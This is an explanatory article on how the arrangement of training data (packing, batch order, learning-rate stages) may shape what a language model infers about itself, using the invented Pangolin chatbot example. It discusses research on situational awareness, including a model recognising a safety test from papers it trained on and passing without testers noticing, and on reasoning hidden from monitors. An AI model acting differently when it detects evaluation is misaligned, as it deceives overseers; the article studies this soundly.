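# How data ordering during training shapes what a model infers about itself

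## How training text is arranged, and what a model can infer from it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Data ordering is how those documents are arranged during training, including which passages the network processes together, which arrive earlier or later, and at what stage each kind of text appears. Some of the documents describe language models, the companies that make them, the tests they undergo and the ways they tend to behave. A model can combine statements from these documents into a conclusion about itself that no single document contained. There is little direct evidence on whether such conclusions depend on data ordering. Most of the relevant experiments measure how well models combine ordinary facts or how an assistant behaves after training, and few measure what a model has inferred about its own situation.

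### From documents to a trained model

Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, short strings of characters that are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens.

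A model trains on sequences of a fixed number of tokens. The company Reflection used sequences of 16,384 tokens for its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the Allen Institute for AI used 8,192 for a family of fully open models, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Hardly any documents are exactly that long, so developers place several in one sequence, which is called document packing. Reflection joins documents end to end, puts a marker token after each, and cuts the resulting stream at fixed intervals. As a result, short web pages sit next to unrelated documents, and long texts are split into pieces. Freeburg (2026) calculates in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that *Moby-Dick* is split into 35 fragments at a length of 8,192 tokens.

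A batch is the set of sequences that the network processes before its weights change. For the two Olmo 3 models a batch held about 4 million and 8 million tokens, or roughly 500 and 1,000 sequences. Beam's published figures work out at about 50 million tokens, some 3,000 sequences. Each batch produces one gradient step:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ · (average over sequences s in batch k of ∇Lₛ(θₖ))

Here θₖ stands for the weights before step k, Lₛ for the loss on sequence s, and ηₖ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Real optimisers also rescale and smooth the gradient, but this formula is enough to show where order begins to matter. The gradients for all the sequences in a batch are computed with the same weights and added together, so order within a batch has no effect. Each batch then changes the weights used to compute the next batch's gradients, so the order of the batches can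 affect the result.

The learning rate follows a schedule. Beam's rose linearly over the first 0.75% of training, then fell along a cosine curve to a thousandth of its peak. The run took just under four weeks, and the same document would have moved the weights much less in the last week than in the first. Late text can still be useful. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the loss falls much faster while the learning rate is decaying than during the rest of training, and developers take advantage of this by saving chosen text for the end. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says it is common practice to introduce high-quality data during the fast part of the decay.

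Developers normally shuffle the documents, and one full pass through them is an epoch. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained in a single pass over 5.93 trillion tokens. Reflection set the number of passes separately for each source. On average, it used code 2.3 times, English web pages 1.5 times, and web pages in other languages 0.7 times, so over a quarter of the web material in other languages was never used. Reflection also fixed the order of the whole run before the first step, and its training program did no further shuffling. In such a run, even a random order is settled in advance, so the developers can inspect it beforehand and repeat it exactly.

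Training also divides into stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on general text, 23.8 trillion tokens in Beam's case. Midtraining is the shorter final stage of base-model training, on selected text. Beam's midtraining used 850 billion tokens weighted towards science and programming, then another 100 billion to lengthen the text the model can handle at once. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually by supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely.

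*OctoThinker* (2025) offers a definition of midtraining but notes that the field has not agreed on one. For questions of order, it matters more that several things change at once when midtraining begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) refreshed the learning rate, lengthened the sequences from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens and brought in better data when they moved their models into midtraining. Reflection also changed its packing method to keep each document whole. Moving a document from pretraining to midtraining therefore changes the conditions under which the model trains on it, as well as when the model sees it.

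A curriculum is a deliberate ordering of training data. The term once implied a progression from easy to hard, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it now covers any strategic ordering. The paper treats midtraining as a coarse curriculum that orders whole bodies of text, whereas older methods ordered single examples. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the term broadly, to mean control over what data a model sees and when.

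### Where arrangement enters

The writer of a document decides how its facts are arranged. Two facts may appear in the same sentence or fifty pages apart, and even the order of the names within a sentence can affect what a model learns. Owain Evans's slides *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs* give the example of a model that learns in training that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. The same model can answer correctly when the original sentence is in its prompt.

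**Inside a sequence**, the packing method decides which documents are neighbours. Whether neighbours can affect one another depends on attention, the mechanism by which the network uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. With cross-document attention, tokens in one packed document can use information from documents earlier in the same sequence. Reflection blocked this when training Beam, so each token could attend only to tokens of its own document. Developers can also choose which documents to pack together. In the last part of midtraining, Reflection packed the code files of a software project into one sequence based on the dependencies between them, and *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) experimentally varied the number of related articles per sequence.

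**Between steps**, the relevant factors are which of two documents comes first, how many steps separate them, and the learning rate when each is used. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six successive stages, then examined its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. The average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line, in the order of training. This is evidence that the network retains information about when it learned something, though that information may not affect any conclusion the model reaches.

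The format and purpose of the text also change between training stages. A statement about AI systems might appear in a news article during pretraining, in one of many commissioned documents during midtraining, or in an assistant's reply during post-training.

Beam's pretraining comprised roughly 1.45 billion sequences spread over about 473,000 steps. Under a plain shuffle, a short document containing fact A and another containing fact B, each seen once, have about a one in 1.45 billion chance of sharing a sequence and a one in 473,000 chance of sharing a step. With a thousand documents for each fact, the chance that any A-document shares a sequence with any B-document is still less than one in a thousand, though about two such pairs could be expected to share a step. At this scale, related facts almost never share a sequence unless an author wrote them together or a developer placed them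 together.

### Out-of-context reasoning

Out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion from facts learned in training, when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the output. The standard example, from the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), is the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won in 1989. This is called a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts linked by a shared term. The shared term, here the year 1989, is called the bridge entity.

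Out-of-context reasoning resembles two easier tasks. With in-context reasoning, the prompt contains both facts and the model only has to combine them. With chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before its answer, so it can write "Swift was born in 1989" and then use the year in the second step. A model reasoning out of context has neither the facts in its prompt nor written steps to work from. Its reasoning is also harder to observe, because a person monitoring the output sees only the conclusion.

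It is also harder to be sure that any reasoning took place. The model might have memorised the whole answer from a page, and Evans concedes that researchers often do not know whether it did. They therefore rely on invented facts or on combinations that nobody is likely to have written down. Evans's slides suggest a standard for success, in which researchers would train one model on "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A implies C", and a second model on only the first two statements. If the second model has done the reasoning, it should behave much like the first whenever A and C are relevant.

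The slides give two possibilities for where the reasoning happens. The network may retrieve the two facts one after the other when it is asked the question, within a single pass of computation. Or it may combine them during training, so that the conclusion is already in the weights. Retrieval at question time requires both facts to be stored in a form that lets one lead to the other, however they got there. Combination during training requires the first fact to be available in some way while the network is learning the second, and packing and order control whether it is.

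*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) draws the boundary differently. It counts as out-of-context reasoning any case where a training document influences the output for a prompt, provided the connection between the two is not obvious and takes real understanding to see. The paper grants that nearly all reasoning by language models fits this definition to some degree. The definition was motivated by safety testing. A model might train on papers describing a particular test and later be given that test in a prompt that does not mention the papers. If it connects the two, it may pass because of what it has read, and the people running the test would see no sign of this.

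That case is a self-inference: out-of-context reasoning whose conclusion is about the model itself, meaning its identity, its situation or its behaviour.

### Three kinds of conclusion about oneself

Conclusions such as "I was made by X" or "this is a test" concern **identity and situation**. A model has situational awareness if it knows that it is a model and knows its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested or deployed. Berglund and colleagues use a demanding definition, which requires a model to know in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, be able to recognise which stage it is in, and hold this as self-locating knowledge. They explain the last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He knows a fact about Brad Pitt, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might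 be Brad Pitt.

A model's correct answer to "who made you?" is weak evidence that it has inferred anything about itself. The post-training data of Tülu 3, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), contained 220 prompts about its identity among some 940,000 examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that the assistant had learned who made it, but also that it sometimes said Ai2 had made other companies' models. Part of what it learned seems to have been a habit of answering "Ai2" to questions about who made an AI model, and a model can have that habit without any concept of itself.

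"I take risks" is a **report of one's own dispositions**, which can be checked against the model's behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured twelve models on nine behavioural evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, and asked the models to predict their own rates. Predictions based on a description of the situation barely correlated with behaviour (+0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you" did at least as well (+0.28). The self-reports therefore contained some information, but about AI assistants as a class. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found, using personality questionnaires, that even strong models did not act in line with the traits they reported.

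The remaining kind consists of **expectations about how AI assistants behave**, which the model then acts out. The text need not be in the first person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training as the stage that draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that account, what the training text says about AI assistants helps shape the Assistant's character. Tice and colleagues tested the idea with synthetic documents, which are model-written texts that developers add to training data to teach chosen facts or expectations. When stories and articles in which AIs behave well made up about 1% of the training tokens, base models cast as an AI assistant chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios drawn from the same sources as the documents, compared with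 45% without the additions. Anthropic uses the approach on its assistant, Claude, and reports that documents about the principles written for Claude, together with fiction about admirable AIs, improved Claude's alignment even though they looked nothing like the tests.

Evidence about one kind need not carry over to another. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about ship dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. Where the two motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version fine-tuned with 2% of the examples replaced by ones favouring profit followed it 13% of the time. In conversation, however, the two versions knew the charter's clauses about equally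 well and claimed about equally often to prefer rules to profit, so measuring only knowledge or self-description would have missed the effect of the 2%.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted and argues that studies throughout the literature conflate memorisation, consistent behaviour and true self-modelling. For example, a model that recognises a public benchmark may only have memorised it. So a training order that helps a model recall who made it might not improve its self-reports, and a finding about either would not show how the model acts.

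### Two documents about Pangolin

An invented example, adapted from the fictitious chatbots in Berglund and colleagues' experiments, shows what a self-inference requires. One training document contains the sentence "Latent AI makes the chatbot Pangolin," and another contains "Latent AI's chatbot answers in German." No document mentions both Pangolin and German. The test is whether the model answers in German when, after training, a prompt addresses it as Pangolin and asks in English what the weather is like.

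To do so with no written steps, the network has to get through the following:

1. It must treat what it has learned about Pangolin as applying to the speaker whose words it is about to produce.
2. It must get from Pangolin to Latent AI, the bridge entity. The first document names the company before the chatbot, so this step runs against the direction of the sentence, and the reversal curse may block it.
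3. It must get from Latent AI to the fact that the company's chatbot answers in German, and take Pangolin to be the chatbot in question.
4. It must turn that description into conduct, by writing German.

The last step goes from declarative to procedural. Declarative data describes how something behaves, like the sentence about German. Procedural data consists of examples of the behaviour, such as a transcript in which Pangolin replies "Es ist sonnig". Training on the transcript would make the task easy, but the model would no longer need to infer anything.

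A failure at any of the four steps produces the same English reply. To locate the failure, an experimenter can ask the trained model who makes Pangolin and which language Latent AI's chatbot uses. If it answers both correctly but still replies in English, the facts are in the weights, and the model is failing either to combine them or to act on the result. A German reply is also ambiguous. Because the prompt supplies the name, the reply does not show that the model worked out its identity without help. The model may be playing a character called Pangolin, in which case the reply is an example of acted-out expectations and is weak evidence of situational awareness.

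The same two sentences can reach the network in many arrangements:

| Arrangement of the two sentences | How one can affect the learning of the other |
|---|---|
| Together in one document | The network can use the earlier sentence while predicting the later one, unless a cut separates them |
| Separate documents in one sequence, with cross-document attention | Much the same, but across a document boundary |
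| Separate documents in one sequence, without cross-document attention | Neither is visible from the other; both contribute to the same gradient step |
| Different sequences in one batch | Neither is visible from the other; both contribute to the same gradient step |
| Different steps, in either order | The later document meets weights that the earlier one has changed |
| Different steps, alternating over several epochs | Each document repeatedly meets weights that the other has changed |
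| Different stages | The later document meets changed weights, and also a different learning rate and different surrounding text |

The third and fourth rows are nearly equivalent, because once a developer blocks cross-document attention, putting two documents in one sequence achieves little more than putting them in one batch. The developer also has to choose where to put examples of behaviour, since transcripts of some other Latent AI product could come before, between or after the two documents.

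Testing any of this fairly requires a data-matched comparison, in which training runs use the same text the same number of times in different arrangements. Writing both facts into a single document does not qualify, because it changes the text as well as the arrangement. Moving a document from pretraining to midtraining can qualify, but the learning rate and sequence length usually change too. To attribute a difference in results to order, an experimenter has to hold those constant or vary them separately.

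## Four views of whether the arrangement matters

What a model infers about itself could depend only on the content of its training text. It could also depend on which facts appeared together, which appeared first, or how far training had progressed when they appeared. Each of these four views has support from published work, but nearly all of that work concerns ordinary facts, prediction loss or an assistant's conduct, so applying it to self-inference is an extrapolation. All four views must also be consistent with how gradient steps combine, which can be derived for the simplest optimiser with a little calculus.

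### What happens when two steps change places

Let A and B be two batches. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of their losses at the starting weights θ₀, and H_A and H_B for the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η takes a step on A:

θ_A = θ₀ − ηg_A

The weights have now moved by −ηg_A, so B's gradient is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. A step on B from there ends at

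θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

By the same reasoning, B followed by A ends at

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the error in this formula is of order η³ when the losses are smooth. Mathematicians call the vector in brackets a Lie bracket, and *Commute Your Domains* had already used it to study the order of training domains. On a test E with gradient g_E, the losses from the two orders differ by about η² times the dot product of g_E with that vector. Changing the order can therefore change the weights without changing the answer to a particular question.

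For example, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has the loss ½(u − 1)², so training on it pulls u towards 1. Batch B has the loss ½(v − u)², so training on it pulls u and v towards each other. At the start, g_A is (−1, 0), and g_B is (0, 0) because u and v are equal. The rows of H_B are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

If A comes first, it moves the weights to (0.1, 0). B then has a gap to close, and moves them to (0.09, 0.01). If B comes first it does nothing, and A then moves the weights to (0.1, 0). The difference is (−0.01, 0.01), exactly what the formula gives: 0.01 times H_B g_A, with H_A g_B equal to zero. Longer schedules behave quite differently from one another:

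| Schedule | Final u | Final v |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B, A | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A, B, A, B … (100 of each) | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| B, A, B, A … (100 of each) | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| 100 of A, then 100 of B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 of B, then 100 of A | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last four runs use the same data the same number of times. It hardly matters which batch goes first when the batches alternate, but if they come in blocks, the order determines whether v moves at all.

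When A and B are in the same batch, they have no order, because both gradients are computed from the same weights. This removes the interaction between them for that step. In the example, the sum of their gradients moves u to 0.1 and leaves v at 0.

One swap matters little because η² is small beside η. With a learning rate of 0.001, swapping A and B changes each weight by a millionth, while the step on A moves u by a thousandth. But moving a block of k steps on B ahead of a block of k steps on A takes k² swaps of neighbouring steps, which is 10,000 swaps for blocks of 100. At the same learning rate, blocks of 100 leave v at about 0.0086 in one order and at 0 in the other, a difference about 8,600 times that of a single swap.

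In a shuffled run, A comes before B about as often as after it, so the contributions mostly cancel. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) describes randomly directed contributions as growing with the square root of the number of steps, like a random walk, while contributions that keep pointing the same way grow in proportion to the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the first kind has grown by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10,000. The individual contributions need not be small. In a toy network learning modular arithmetic, LeDoux attributed about 85% of each epoch's cumulative gradient norm to order, even with fresh shuffling.

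The formula becomes less accurate as training moves the model further from its starting weights. Sweeney used it to predict which order of two text domains, such as legal documents and computer code, would leave a small Llama model with the lower loss on a third domain. The predictions were right 93% of the time with one training step per domain, 82% with 20 steps and 65% with 50. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

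Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. The common optimiser AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, so a gradient early in a window of steps affects more of the window's updates than a late one. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026), a gradient's weight in the outcome of a 16-step window falls from 0.815 at the first position to 0.100 at the last. This makes the effect of order within the window proportional to η rather than η², and so potentially much larger. Reshuffling can average the effect away over many windows, but until then the formula for plain gradient descent is unreliable. With AdamW, its predictions at 20 steps were right only 57% of the time.

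### Content decides

An ideal statistical learner would reach the same conclusion from the same independent observations in any order, because it would multiply their probabilities and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. According to the forum post *the training example lie bracket*, neural networks trained with plain gradient steps depart from this ideal only at second order in the learning rate. If these departures cancel over a long shuffled run, what a model infers should depend on what the text contains and how often.

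The "golden path" hypothesis of *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) is a version of this idea. When training keeps supplying new examples, the noise from small random batches makes the weights fluctuate around the path that noiseless gradient descent would take, and models trained with different amounts of noise learn similar functions. *Pythia* (2023) found that the passages a model could recite were scattered through its training as if at random, and concludes that order has little effect. The analysis supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because it looked at where memorised passages fell within an order and did not compare two orders. The best support that concerns inference itself is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which models worked out a hidden fact from clues in thousands of separate documents.

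If the content view is right, any two shuffles of the corpus should produce German replies from Pangolin equally often, apart from chance variation between runs. If the replies come out in English, adding more documents about Latent AI, worded in more ways, should fix the problem. Berglund and colleagues found something similar, as their models acted on descriptions of chatbots only after training on paraphrases of those descriptions.

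However, the argument from averaging holds only if the data is shuffled and repeated. It doesn't apply when a developer saves documents about AI for midtraining, because that data isn't shuffled in with the rest. Nor does it apply to two facts that appear once each, because they have a single order and nothing cancels its effect. In the two-weight example, one pass of B and then A leaves v at exactly 0, while 100 alternations bring it close to 1 whichever batch goes first.

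### Togetherness decides

Attention can link two sentences directly only if they share a training sequence. Otherwise, the link depends on small changes to the weights. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2021) formalized this intuition as a theorem in *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning*.

Separation rank measures how far a network's output can depend on a combination of two sentences. It is the smallest R for which the output can be written as f₁(A)h₁(B) + … + f_R(A)h_R(B), where each f depends only on sentence A and each h only on sentence B. At rank 1, the output cannot reflect whether the two sentences fit together. For sentences in the same sequence, the logarithm of the rank can grow roughly in proportion to the network's width times its depth, L layers. For sentences in successive training steps, L in the bound is replaced by L − ½log₃(1/η), where η is the learning rate. Learning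 rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ therefore lower the bound by as much as removing about four to six layers would.

This penalty would do little harm to a model with dozens of layers, though Levine and colleagues suspect that the real one is larger. The proof also concerns a simplified network that processes each sentence once, so it does not show what many repetitions could achieve. The stronger evidence comes from experiments on how models combine facts in general. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that models could combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning only if the facts had appeared in the same document or prompt. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* extends the idea to separate documents packed into one sequence, where some packing methods worked better than no packing.

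If a model can only combine two facts that appear together in training, one trained on the two Pangolin sentences in separate sequences could correctly say who makes Pangolin and which language Latent AI's chatbot uses, and still reply in English. Moving the sentences earlier or later, or reversing their order, would not help. Putting them in one document would help, and packing them into one sequence might, if cross-document attention is on. In a shuffled run of Beam's size, related documents almost never share a sequence, so what a model could infer about itself would depend largely on which facts people writing about AI put in the same document.

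One important exception is that Balesni and colleagues' models did combine an invented fact with one they already knew from pretraining. If Latent AI's German-speaking chatbot had been widely covered in the news, a single new document naming Pangolin as that chatbot might be enough for a model to combine the two facts.

### Sequence decides

A network may need to learn to use stored facts separately from learning to store them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, propose a mechanism with three groups of components. One group stores the new fact as a change in its weights. A group upstream turns the prompt into a query that retrieves the fact, and a group downstream turns the retrieved fact into an answer.

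Feng and colleagues hypothesise that the upstream and downstream parts develop when a model trains on consequences of facts it has already learned. Suppose a network has stored that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and then trains on a sentence saying that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Retrieving the stored fact would make "Japanese" easier to predict, so the gradient strengthens whatever route leads from the name to the city to the language. Once the route exists, the network can use it for other people and cities. If the sentence about Japanese had come first, the network would have had no stored fact to retrieve and could only have memorised the sentence as a separate fact. Feng and colleagues tested the prediction on ordinary facts like these, and found that models failed to generalise when every fact came after its consequences.

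The two-weight example works the same way. B trains v to follow u, which has no effect until A has moved u.

On this view, Pangolin's behaviour depends on the order of the material about other chatbots. Suppose the corpus first describes fifty chatbots and their makers, and later includes transcripts in which those chatbots behave as described. The transcripts follow from facts the network has already stored, so training on them should teach it to turn a chatbot's description into behaviour. Pangolin can then answer in German, even though the corpus has no transcripts of it. If the transcripts came first, the network would memorise fifty habits without learning to connect descriptions to behaviour, and Pangolin would answer in English.

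This prediction is harder to test when the data is shuffled. In a large mixed corpus, nearly every common fact is followed by some of its consequences, so the sequence view and the content view both predict that one shuffle will do about as well as another. Their predictions differ for data arranged in blocks and for material that appears only once.

### Stage decides

As training proceeds, the learning rate falls and the network's capacity fills up, and post-training comes at the end. Researchers who think the stage at which a model sees data matters most disagree about whether early or late data has more influence.

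The case for early text is that later learning builds on it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) argue for "alignment from token zero" in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They reason that pretraining covers far more contexts than post-training, which gives a model more chances to connect values with situations. Their models followed a set of written principles more faithfully when text expressing those principles appeared throughout pretraining than when it appeared only at the end.

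Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, describe a possible mechanism called primacy bias, in which small networks commit units to early data and then have trouble reusing them for later data. Their language models ended with a higher loss on English when they started on code, mathematics, German or Finnish than when they started on English. But the models that started on English also trained on more of it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of order from that of quantity. The bias almost vanished in image classifiers, which the researchers could make very large for their task. This supports the content view for networks with spare capacity.

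Text seen late in training has an advantage because little comes after it to overwrite it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that models in the Pythia family remembered the final batches best, which seems to conflict with the earlier conclusion that order hardly affects memorisation. The paper suggests that a high learning rate lets new information overwrite old, while the small steps at the end of training leave recent material intact. Tice and colleagues likewise got most of the benefit of their stories about well-behaved AIs by adding them only in the last 10% of base-model training.

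Text seen late in pretraining may also affect how a model responds to further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, compared models that behaved almost identically after supervised fine-tuning. They found that models whose pretraining had ended on safety text kept more of their tendency to refuse harmful requests through the next stage of training.

These two versions make opposite predictions about Pangolin. If early text has the larger effect, putting documents about Latent AI at the start of pretraining should lead to more German replies from the finished assistant than putting the same documents at the end. If late text has the larger effect, putting them at the start should lead to fewer. Both versions could still be right about different outcomes, since learning a company's name is different from acquiring a stable disposition. Minder and colleagues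 themselves found that late text was enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat its safeguards.

### What a fair test must hold fixed

A fair test requires every run to train on the same text the same number of times. Adding a late stage to only one run breaks that condition.

The learning rate and the delay before testing are harder to control, because a document's position determines both in an ordinary run. A late document produces smaller updates, and the network has less time to forget it. Minder and colleagues matched the tokens that contributed to the loss in their early and late runs, but the late run trained on them while the learning rate was falling.

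One solution is to keep the learning rate constant while the model trains on the documents in question, then train every run on the same long stretch of unrelated text before testing. With blocks of 100 steps followed by 10,000 steps of other text, the delay between training on a document and testing differs by only about 1% between the two orders. Testing at several points during that stretch would also show whether an effect of order is fading.

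Lu and colleagues ran a useful partial version of this experiment, training two models on the same web text and the same safety text in opposite orders, which removes any difference in content. It cannot separate the benefit of coming second from the benefit of being recent, though whatever text a developer puts last will have both.

Both orders should start from the same weights and draw the same examples into each batch, as Sweeney arranged. The comparison then has to be repeated over several seeds, because an accidental feature of one shuffle can look like an effect of the design. Sweeney's study of optimiser memory calculates that a test at the 5% significance level needs about 15.7(σ/Δ)² runs on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ, where σ is the spread of results between shuffles. When Sweeney compared two mixtures of mathematics and code on a small Llama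 model, this came to 8 runs a side at the lowest learning rate and over 170 at the highest. Few experiments on order come near the larger number, so small differences between single runs are weak evidence.

### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether a model can infer something about itself from facts scattered across documents that it never saw together. If only content matters, it can, given enough documents, but if the facts must appear together, it can do so only when it was already familiar with one of them. *Connecting the Dots* reports success and Balesni and colleagues report failures, but both results may hold, because gathering many clues about one unknown is a different task from linking two facts through a third.

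Packing two unchanged documents into one sequence gives a cleaner contrast. If it matters that documents appear together, packing should help, but it should have almost no effect once the developer blocks cross-document attention. On the content view, packing should make no difference with or without the block.

Reversing the order of facts and their consequences tests the sequence view against both of these, as long as no two of the documents share a sequence. A related question is whether a description of an assistant works better before or after training on examples of its behaviour. Under the sequence view, the description should come first. Under the late version of the stage view, whichever of the two the developer most wants the model to keep should come last.

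Proponents of the stage view disagree about whether text about AI has more effect early or late in training. The answer may depend on whether the test measures the model's knowledge or its behavior, and on how much further training comes between the text and the test.

Repeated shuffled passes give every fact a chance to come before its consequences, so any advantage from the order of documents should shrink with each epoch. But an advantage from putting documents in the same training sequence should persist, because the network can't use one document as context for another in a separate sequence, however many times it trains on both.

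## Inferring facts about oneself from shuffled, scattered text

If only the content of the training text matters, a model should be able to infer facts about itself from statements scattered across many documents in no particular order. Experiments from 2023 to 2025 tested parts of this idea. The first trained models on descriptions of chatbots and tested whether the models acted on them. Later experiments trained models on clues to a hidden fact and tested whether they could work it out. The last kind trained models on examples of a tendency and tested whether they could describe it as their own. Only this last kind measures what a model reports about itself, and none measures whether a model knows its situation. All of them fine-tuned existing models on small sets of short examples, so they show what a model can pick up after pretraining.

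### Acting on a description

For their experiments, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots with one task each. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of them performing their tasks. A test prompt then named a chatbot and gave it an input, and the model wrote the reply.

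At first the researchers fine-tuned the model on one sentence per chatbot, repeated 300 times. The model then performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring of one task. Five passes through the data gave a worse result than one.

They then had ChatGPT reword each description 300 times, producing sentences such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose to 17%, and to 37% when the data also included descriptions of three other chatbots and 50 example exchanges for each, from which the model could learn that a chatbot's description predicts its replies. With the example exchanges but without the rewordings, accuracy stayed near zero.

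Accuracy varied widely between the tasks behind these averages. In the 37% condition, GPT-3 was right every time as Quokka, 70% of the time as Raccoon and 60% as Aardvark, but it never answered in German as Pangolin. The same model's average also ranged from 5% to 42% across seven wordings of the test prompt.

Larger models did better, with scores rising from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 37% for the largest. Even the smallest learned to state the descriptions correctly when asked, but it lacked the ability to act on them. This was partly because small models were less able to do the tasks at all, since they also did worse when the description was in the prompt.

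In a two-hop version, the prompt identified Pangolin only as Latent's AI assistant or as the assistant with a 64k context window, and separate documents linked those labels to its name. The best model scored 9%. Scores on most tasks were close to zero, but with one prompt the GPT-3 models answered in German on most test inputs. They probably had to combine two documents to do this, although later experiments on ordinary facts have found that models often fail to combine two new facts.

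Berglund and colleagues also tested the effect of scattering by mixing the descriptions and examples with ordinary web text. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the data. This result is encouraging for the content view, but in real pretraining the documents about any one chatbot would be a tiny fraction of the text.

In another experiment, the model had to infer which of two invented news outlets was more reliable, which no single document stated. The outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the data also included a description with no outlet attached, which agreed with one outlet more often than the other. When these descriptions matched TechNews 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's description for the remaining 20 chatbots 92% of the time. When they matched 90% of the time, it always did. The model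 only had to state each chatbot's task, which is easier than performing it. Still, a model learning about itself from the web would need to infer which sources are reliable, because much of what people write about AI systems is wrong or out of date.

### Why wording may matter more than order

Berglund and colleagues leave open why rewording helps so much. One plausible explanation is that when the same sentence appears 300 times, the network can lower its loss by memorising it as a string of words. Once the network predicts "German" with near certainty after "The Pangolin AI replies in", further copies produce almost no gradient, so their position in training makes little difference.

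Three hundred different sentences are harder to memorise than one. They all link Pangolin to German, so a change to the weights that strengthens this link lowers the loss on all of them. The network can then use the fact in many contexts, perhaps including a test prompt unlike any training document. Some rewordings also put German before Pangolin, so the network learns the link in both directions and avoids the reversal curse.

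On this account, rearranging 300 identical sentences has no effect, because every arrangement is the same. Order could matter only once the network stores the fact in a usable form. The experiments fit this account but don't establish it, because the researchers varied the wording but not the order.

### A city known only by its distances

Unlike the chatbot documents, which state their facts outright, the training data in *Connecting the Dots* contained only clues. The researchers gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about each coded city's distance and direction from a known city. A system prompt described the model as working for a GPS company that encodes cities as numbers. No training example gave a coded city's real name or asked the model for it.

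Suppose City 50337 is Paris. One example puts it 16,900 km from Sydney, so it lies on a circle around Sydney. Another puts it 11,800 km from Santiago, which gives a second circle. Two circles generally cross at two points, and a third distance can decide between them. The researchers added up to 200 km of random error to each distance and then rounded it, so each circle was a wide band, and it took many examples to narrow down the location. They also left out every known city within 2,000 km, so the model couldn't copy the location of a nearby one.

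Each example was a separate document, so the model never saw them together. It saw 5,045 of them for each coded city, in a single pass. When asked afterwards which city a code stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to pick a typical food from five options, giving the right one a probability of 57% when the wrong ones were drawn from nearby countries.

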